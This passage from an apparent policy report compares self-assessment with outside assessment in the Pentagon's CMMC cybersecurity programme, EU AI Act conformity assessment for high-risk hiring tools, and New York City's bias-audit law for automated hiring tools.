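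The 2022 result of ten violations out of ten is alarming, but it is better evidence that few contractors met the full standard than that many of them misstated their scores. Failing any one of the 110 requirements is a violation. If a company had a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only about 11% of the time. A contractor that honestly reported a score of 100 could still be in violation. The result also doesn't give a failure rate for suppliers as a whole, because research contractors may differ from companies that machine parts or repair trucks.

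It counts heavily against treating a contractor's general assurance of compliance as proof, because these companies had a contractual duty, a published standard and years to prepare.

### Which contractors need an outside assessor

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which kept the 110 requirements but changed the evidence that contractors must provide. The department announced a first version in 2019, simplified it after complaints about cost and complexity, and completed the main rule in October 2024. The table shows the arrangement as planned and during the suspension that began in July 2026.

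| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessor under the full plan | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information unrelated to defence | 110 | The contractor, every three years | The contractor |
| 2, certified | Defence-related controlled information | 110 | An accredited outside organisation, every three years | The contractor |
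| 3 | Controlled information critical to defence | 134 | The government, every three years | The contractor, probably against the 110 |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The bracket maker's drawings are defence-related, so it would normally need an outside assessor, who would read its policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures.

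The design follows the rule that a larger possible loss justifies a more expensive check. But CSIS found that large contractors often demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors that didn't currently need access to controlled information, in case they needed it later. This gives a large contractor some protection at little cost to itself, because the subcontractor has to meet the requirements.

### What an outside assessment costs

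The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Outside assessments are the most expensive, at $104,670 to $117,768 per business, according to the law firm Pillsbury in *DoD CMMC Phase II*. CSIS cites a department estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment. The assessor would receive about $31,000 of that, and most of the rest would cover the company's own time preparing evidence and taking part.

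These estimates leave out the cost of the security itself, reasonably, because contractors should have had it in place since 2017. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that supports small firms, counted much more. It estimated about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026).

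The agency's second figure weakens the case it was meant to support. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise alike, ending the department's requirement for outside assessors would cut the larger bill by about a third, from $593,800 to $388,600. A small company that can't afford the first amount may not be able to afford the second either.

The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay. In December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, with another 28 organisations at earlier stages of approval. If only one in ten of the 200,000 companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each of the 92 organisations would have to complete about 72 a year. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors to cut waiting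 times and fees.

Officials told GAO they could deal with such problems by waiving the assessments. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that companies had done what they said.

Approving assessors faster would carry its own risk. An assessment organisation must pass a government assessment of its own systems before the programme's accreditation body, the Cyber AB, can authorise it. Assessors need training and certification, and those who lead assessments also need at least five years of experience in cybersecurity and three in assessment or audit. Meeting these conditions shows that an organisation can protect a client's files and that its assessors know the standard, but not how often they pass a company that the government's own team would have failed.

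### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July, the Department of War suspended outside assessments, four months before they were due to become a widespread condition of new contracts. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and said CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days.

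With outside assessments suspended, contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report cyber incidents, score themselves and affirm the result. The government also continues to assess selected contractors itself. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026), Ramish and Prince, two government contracts lawyers, point out that CMMC had replaced many self-assessments with outside ones and sharply limited how many security gaps a company could promise to fix later. The suspension left those limits in place, so companies now have to claim more than they did before CMMC, with much the same checking.

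A memo of 3 September required purchasing staff to follow the suspension. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that officials must remove outside assessments from existing contracts and open invitations to bid. Companies may still seek certification voluntarily, and BDO noted in the summer that assessors were still scheduling and performing assessments. Like Microsoft's certificate, a voluntary one could be quite informative, because getting it would cost a company with poor security much more.

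Davies defended the review in September by saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment only captures a point in time. Both statements are true, but they apply at least as well to self-assessments, which are also snapshots and come with less evidence. They are reasons to check more often or to check the most important requirements, not to rely on the company's own answer. Davies also said that CMMC hadn't addressed how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattack, which is a more serious criticism because it concerns what the standard covers.

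Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed any loosening of the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). Congress was considering a cheaper remedy for small firms. According to Pillsbury, a proposed provision in the annual defence bill would create a $50 million grant programme to help pay for outside assessments. At $31,000 each, that would cover the assessors' fees for about 1,600 companies. The programme would be a modest start, but it would cover the cost that the suspension removed while keeping the outside assessments.

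The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said that over half favoured a pause and some reform. In internal summaries of 997 responses, respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information needed protection, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's account of reporting by Federal News Network. Some also objected to assessors' fees. Most of these costs come from the security requirements, which the department kept.

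If the bracket maker can't tell which drawings count as controlled, it can't tell which computers to score, so its score may be inaccurate. An outside assessor would have the same difficulty, so marking documents more clearly would improve both self-assessments and outside assessments.

In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term options, including clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of documents, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of outside assessments. As of 30 October, the department had approved none of them. The original deadline of 10 November no longer applied, the department had set no new date, and contractors were still scoring themselves.

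### The penalty for a false score

A contractor that misstates its score risks a fraud case under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a fine for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment or a false statement that supports one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without asking the engineers can expose the company to liability. The warning on the government's civilian software form was narrower and covered only wilful falsehoods.

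The law also encourages insiders to come forward. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. A network administrator who knows that the two-factor sign-in doesn't exist may have both the evidence and a financial reason to sue.

The government has taken legal action over contractors' cybersecurity claims. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million with MORSECORP, a defence contractor, and $875,000 with the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and notes that a false certification creates liability even if no breach occurs. MORSECORP reportedly had a positive score on file when an assessment put its true score at −142. Failing a requirement deducts at most five points, so a company with that score would be failing at least 51 of the 110 requirements. A few generous judgements are unlikely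 to explain an error that large.

The Justice Department has continued to pursue such cases during the suspension, under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. Ramish and Prince expect contractors' legal exposure to grow, because more companies now depend on a status they affirmed themselves. An outside assessor might have found an inflated score before the company signed anything.

### Whether liability keeps scores honest

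The size of the penalty matters less if few companies expect to pay it. A firm might save the $388,600 in the Small Business Administration's estimate by neglecting its security, and lose as much as MORSECORP paid if caught. Neglect would then save it money on average if the chance of being caught were below about 8%. For a small company with small contracts, the government's losses and the settlement would probably be lower, so deterring it would take a higher chance of being caught. This calculation leaves out lost contracts, legal fees and honesty, all of which make cheating less attractive.

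Whistleblowers are also more likely at large contractors than at small ones. A large contractor has security staff who can see that a score is wrong, and some of them will leave on bad terms. At a twelve-person machine shop, the owner may run the computers, work out the score and sign the affirmation. The threat of an insider's lawsuit is therefore probably weakest among small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers.

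The law also doesn't punish honest mistakes. A company that misreads a requirement, or believes in good faith that a laptop falls outside the assessment, may post a badly wrong score without being reckless. Fear of a lawsuit can make such a company more careful, but it doesn't give the company the expertise it lacks.

The government can weaken the penalty by continuing to buy from companies it knows to be failing. The law covers only falsehoods that are material to the decision to pay, and the US Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government regularly pays despite knowing of a certain kind of violation, that is strong evidence that the violation isn't material. A contractor could try to use this as a defence, but the department made that harder in November 2025, when it began to make a self-assessment a condition of winning some contracts.

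*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors doubted their self-assessments even as the scores reached an all-time high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described two surveys with similar findings. The companies behind those surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell security products and compliance services to defence contractors. They gain when contractors worry about their scores, which is a good reason to distrust any precise error rate drawn from such surveys.

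The admissions are still some evidence, because a contractor has little to gain by telling a pollster that its score may be wrong. The rise in scores is harder to interpret. Some companies may have improved their security to qualify for contracts, while others, needing an 88, may have marked themselves more generously, and the scores alone don't show which companies did which.

The Inspector General's findings suggest that liability wasn't enough in the years before CMMC. The False Claims Act already applied to contractors in 2022, when all ten the Inspector General examined fell short. But the Justice Department had launched its cybersecurity initiative only in late 2021, so that result isn't a fair test of determined enforcement.

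The government's own assessments could be a better test if officials chose some companies at random instead of visiting only those that look suspicious. Random selection would also give the owner of the twelve-person machine shop a reason to expect a visit. Liability can't do much for the government once someone has stolen the drawings, because triple damages won't get them back.

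## Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union plans to use self-assessment, as the Pentagon does, for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. Its AI Act of 2024 classes such systems as *high-risk* and sets requirements for them, but lets most providers judge for themselves whether they comply. The Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name the *provider*, and the employer or bank that uses it the *deployer*. None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

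Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants' CVs from 0 to 100. When 800 people apply to manage a warehouse, it shows the recruiter the 20 with the highest scores. Once the Act's rules apply, the company itself will have to decide whether the tool is high-risk and, if so, whether it meets the requirements.

### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, one of which is employment. A system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts one that poses no significant risk because it does only one of these things:

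- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- looks for patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment that falls under a listed use

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that these conditions are exhaustive and that the European Commission reads them narrowly. A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating things like their reliability or performance at work, can't use the exemption at all.

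The CV tool almost certainly wouldn't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are "a primary input for decision-making". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also notes that human involvement alone isn't enough for an exemption. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the company couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by banning use for hiring in its terms of service if its marketing promotes that use.

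A simpler product that extracts qualifications from CVs into a searchable database would be exempt. The Commission's page describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, so even the Commission can confuse the categories. If a later update put the best candidates first in the search results, the product would be ranking people and would probably lose its exemption, and the company would have to notice this itself. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the exemption offers limited relief for workplace tools, although the guidelines are drafts and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

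A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, show it to a national authority on request, and register the product in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. The Omnibus kept it but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the product is available. An entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, such as a "narrow procedural task", but will not explain why the provider believes it applies.

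The European Union presented the cut as a way to reduce costs, while calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The cut seems to save little, because the provider still has to write the full reasoning for its own files. It could lose more than it saves, because an inspector with a thousand entries to review could have used the summaries to pick out the least convincing ones.

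### Assessing the tool

After accepting that its tool is high-risk, the company moves to *conformity assessment*, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The Act's requirements for the tool cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

The company first needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for designing and testing the tool, handling data and dealing with problems after sale. It also compiles *technical documentation* on how it built the tool, what data it used and how the tool performed in tests. For the CV tool, the documentation should include how often the tool ranks a suitable candidate too low and whether it scores women's CVs differently from equivalent CVs from men.

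It then follows a procedure called *internal control*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The company checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool match the documentation.

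If the company is satisfied, it signs an EU *declaration of conformity*, which it must keep for ten years. It adds the CE mark, also found on toys and phone chargers, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. It can then sell the tool throughout the EU, though nobody outside the company has examined it.

This is still far better evidence than a ticked box. The documentation must include dated, signed test reports, so an inspector could later repeat the tests. But the company chooses the measures and pass marks, as long as it sets them in advance and they suit the tool's purpose. It could accept a five-point gap between men's and women's average scores that a stricter assessor might reject. The employer that buys the tool gets instructions and accuracy figures but has no general right to the full documentation.

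The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so providers have some reason to describe future changes broadly.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

A *notified body* is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out when a provider needs one. This sometimes depends on *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a product that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

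| System | Who assesses it | Difference made by harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | None |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition or emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider qualifies for self-assessment and chooses it | The provider qualifies only by applying the standards in full |
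| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires | Where that law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves, they must also follow standards covering the AI requirements |

The Commission can issue its own specifications where standards are missing. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body. Otherwise the provider can choose any notified body, which creates the incentive problem discussed later for auditors in general.

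The organisations writing the Act's harmonised standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

If the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission hasn't issued substitutes, providers of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body. The CV tool's provider will still assess itself, using phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" as its criteria. These are less specific than the 110 numbered requirements and points scale that the maker of landing-gear brackets uses. So the lack of standards makes self-assessment less reliable for hiring tools without adding any outside check.

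### What applies in December 2026

A company selling the CV tool today doesn't need to classify it, compile technical documentation for the Act, sign a declaration or register anything. It doesn't have to report serious incidents under the high-risk rules either, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. Article 43 has formally applied since August, because the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But the rules that make a system high-risk have been postponed, so no system is subject to Article 43 yet.

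Some tools may never need an assessment. If the company launches its CV tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if it later makes a significant change to the design. It can keep selling new copies of the same version. A company that doubts its tool would pass therefore has a reason to launch early and describe every update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

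National authorities don't appear ready to inspect these systems. The European Union attributed the delay partly to their late establishment and partly to the missing standards. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, is more optimistic, based on the agenda of a September meeting of the European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate. The agenda included enforcement priorities, market surveillance and conformity assessment before sale. But an agenda is weak evidence that inspectors know how to test a hiring tool, and they can't have practised on compulsory high-risk files because no company has had to produce one yet.

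One new rule does apply to the photo app introduced at the start. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans cover systems intended to produce such material, and any system for which it is a foreseeable and reproducible result if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" it.

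Under the preamble to the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the images. An ineffective filter therefore isn't enough, and a rival's better results can count against the provider, much as those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama did against Grok in Reuters' tests. The ban doesn't settle the app stores' argument over swimwear, though, because it doesn't cover partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. An app that puts strangers in bikinis could comply.

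The photo app's maker doesn't have to declare or register anything to show that it complies with this ban. Regulators therefore avoid receiving many unverified statements, but they will learn about a bad filter only by testing apps or receiving complaints.

### What stands behind the declaration

When the high-risk rules apply, a national market surveillance authority will be able to demand the CV tool's technical documentation and the data used to train and test it. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found the documents, data and tests insufficient. This order suits a hiring tool because an inspector can learn more about bias by submitting matched CVs than by reading code.

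If the company had wrongly classified its ranking tool as exempt, the authority could order it to comply. The company would face a fine if it had misclassified the tool to get around the rules, or if it then failed to correct the problem. As under the US purchasing rules for AI, the company might not be fined for an honest mistake that it promptly corrected.

A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower figure for small ones, and the Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat bigger firms. If the CV company's turnover is €4 million, its maximum fines are €120,000 and €40,000. Complying might well cost more than that.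 The authority's power to take the tool off the market is probably a stronger threat than the fines.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, responsibility for some systems, including AI built into very large online platforms and most systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. If Google sold a CV tool based on Gemini, it would answer to the AI Office, while a small company renting the same model would answer to a national authority. The office should also be able to enforce the new image ban against Grok's own app and the Grok account on X, whereas Ofcom's powers mostly didn't cover the standalone chatbot.

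The AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system, enter its premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses a formally ordered inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. If the office finds a breach, it can also charge the company for the cost of supervision. In the photo store's calculation, this lowers *c*, the cost of checking, only for products where the check finds a breach.

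If a company under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can make them legally binding and close the case in return. The company can be fined for breaking them, and the office can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information. Apple's only comparable means of enforcing the moderation plan it demanded from xAI was its threat to remove the app.

### What happened with older CE-marked products

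Europe has decades of experience with the CE mark. Makers of most electrical goods apply it based on their own declarations, including a declaration that they have kept substances such as lead within legal limits. The European Chemicals Agency reported in 2023 that inspectors in 26 countries had checked more than 2,400 consumer products and found that about 18% broke EU chemicals rules. Among electrical products such as chargers, cables, headphones and toys, the share was 52%, mostly because of lead in solder.

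Inspectors tend to choose products they suspect, so the rate for all electrical goods is probably lower. The campaign also didn't check for electric shock or fire hazards. Even so, many of these makers sold products that broke an old rule with a clear limit and a cheap laboratory test. Some may have trusted a supplier's word about the solder, as app developers trusted the makers of ready-made code. The CV tool's provider will have no standard test to use, and the rule it must follow is new and sets a vague limit.

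Outside certification can fail too. Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Implants were too risky for self-certification, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. In 2010 French regulators discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

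TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 ruling in a German patient's case. The firm announced every visit in advance, never looked at PIP's business records and never had an implant tested. PIP's founder told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence. Checking the silicone invoices, or having a laboratory test one implant bought from a hospital supplier, might have exposed the fraud years earlier.

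The court held that the rules then in force didn't generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but that the body had to act if it had evidence that a product might not comply. The EU has since required unannounced audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

The PIP case is a good argument for examining the product as well as the paperwork, but not for self-assessment, because a company willing to deceive an inspector would also have signed a false declaration. Under the AI Act, as in the PIP case, a notified body assesses a quality management system and technical documentation. It can also test the AI system itself, and must do so if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it. If it accepts those tests too easily, it could repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake of relying on paperwork without examining the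 product.

### Whether providers should assess themselves

In the Act's preamble, lawmakers argued mainly that professional certifiers had little experience with AI, so outside assessment should at first cover only a few kinds of system. The delays since then support this argument. If every hiring, credit and education tool needed a notified body's assessment by December 2027, providers could face the same queues as American defence contractors, and small companies would probably wait longest.

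The other argument for self-assessment is cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. But she objects mainly to the requirements, which self-assessment doesn't remove. The Small Business Administration estimated that defence contractors would still bear about two-thirds of the cost without an outside assessor.

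The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took the opposite view in a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed Act. They asked for outside assessment to be the general rule for high-risk AI because its risks weren't yet fully understood.

Their case is particularly strong for hiring tools, because the people harmed can rarely tell. Someone whose charger overheats can complain to the shop, but an applicant whom a CV tool ranks 640th out of 800 just gets a rejection and doesn't know that a better tool would have put her in the top 20. The employer doesn't know either, because it never meets her. With few complaints to prompt an investigation, a mistaken declaration could go uncorrected for years.

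Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other non-biometric uses without a new law from Parliament. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. To learn how well self-assessment is working, it will need national authorities to test a random sample of self-assessed tools, including tools that nobody has complained about.

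## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City already requires outside audits of tools like the CV ranker, and has enforced the requirement since July 2023. But each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, it does so only if the employer:

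- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by people

If the warehouse is in Brooklyn and its recruiter reads only the 20 CVs that the tool ranks highest, the law applies. If she instead gives equal weight to the tool's score, years of experience and a written test when choosing whom to interview, the law doesn't apply, even though the software and the scores are the same.

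An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer needn't offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

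The law bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped build or sell the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but doesn't approve auditors. The employer or vendor chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit.

### How the audit measures bias

The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the rates are 40% and 30%:

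impact ratio for women = 30% / 40% = 0.75

The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. The ratio here is below 0.8, though selecting two more women would have raised it to 0.81.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require any specific action in response to the results. The employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

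For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top-ranked applicants. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for the warehouse job, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the recruiter sees only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, a woman is only a quarter as likely as a man to reach the recruiter. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published audits and criticised them for relying on measures that don't match how employers use the tools.

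They also found that many tools could break the four-fifths rule once they accounted for missing demographic data. If an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.85. If another 20 rejected women left the question about sex blank, including them lowers the ratio to 0.71. The auditor has to report how many people are missing from the calculation, but can't know which group they belong to.

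### What a missing audit means

A New York employer that decides its own tool is exempt doesn't have to publish anything, while an EU provider that decides the same will still have to register the tool and keep its reasoning on file.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

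The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, so the share with an audit online, 5%, is probably higher than the share among similar employers. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

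The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that theirs fall outside the law, and some may have hidden a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that show they comply but can't tell how many of the rest were required to, a problem Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

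A later search didn't resolve the uncertainty. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may only store CVs or schedule interviews, which the law doesn't cover.

The published results may also be better than usual. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer's lawyer could easily recommend not posting, because a year of daily fines comes to at most $547,500, whereas a published ratio of 0.75 could help someone bring a much more expensive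 discrimination case.

### The auditors' difficulties

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people involved in the audits, many of them auditors. The interviewees described the definition of a covered tool as a huge loophole, and those who had followed the drafting blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. One said the first hurdle was clients asking whether an audit was worth the money.

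Auditors often struggled to obtain data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually runs the tool and holds the records. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems and sensitive data, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit needed. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also made data harder to obtain.

The rules don't specify which records to use and only require the summary to explain the choice. The same auditor said anyone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors inferred them from names anyway. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. An audit based on that assumption can't detect whether the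 tool treats men and women differently.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can share an audit based on pooled data if they contribute their own records or have never used the tool. They don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, so the Brooklyn warehouse could rely on an audit based mostly on data about nurses and accountants.

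### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints. To test the complaint system, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

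Even a perfect hotline would probably have received few complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave its score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. If all 17 were real, the department caught at most about 6% of them, compared with the 90% of bad apps that the check in the photo store example was assumed to catch. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it consulted neither when judging these cases.

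All 32 companies the department reviewed came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review couldn't have found an employer that had wrongly exempted itself.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, would see little evidence however many employers were breaking the law. Limited resources are a more reasonable defence, although using an existing workbook requires few.

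The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix complaint handling, track when yearly audits are due, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

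### What changed in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decision-making. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

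Wright and colleagues thought Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If Levine uses them to ask employers how they treat a tool's scores, he could reach companies that have published nothing.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how hiring tools affect the city's own workforce. Private employers still decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies.

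### Would a public explanation have helped?

The city could have required every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to publish either an audit or a short statement explaining why the law doesn't apply. The statement would name the tool and describe how recruiters use its output, and a manager would sign it. Employers without such software could file a single sentence saying so. Most could do this in under an hour, and the city could put the statements and audits in one public register. The table applies this idea to the seven explanations that Wright and colleagues give for a missing audit or notice.

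| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer in breach? | What the requirement would change |
|---|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No | It would state this publicly |
| It hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered | Probably nothing |
| It decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it decided wrongly | Others could read and dispute its reasons |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool | It would have to stop, admit the breach or lie |
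| It is withholding an audit | Yes, if it uses a covered tool | It would have to publish or lie |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not for that reason | Little, because the notice is already lawful |
| It posted the audit somewhere obscure | Probably, because the rule requires clear posting | Anyone could find the audit in the register |

The statement would still be a self-attestation, and "our recruiters give the score equal weight" is as easy to write as the photo store's box is to tick. But it is specific enough to check. The Brooklyn warehouse's software may record which CVs the recruiter opened. If she rejected 780 applicants without opening their CVs, she can't have weighed anything except the score. The department could ask a random sample of employers for the records of one vacancy each, and fine those whose statements were careless or false.

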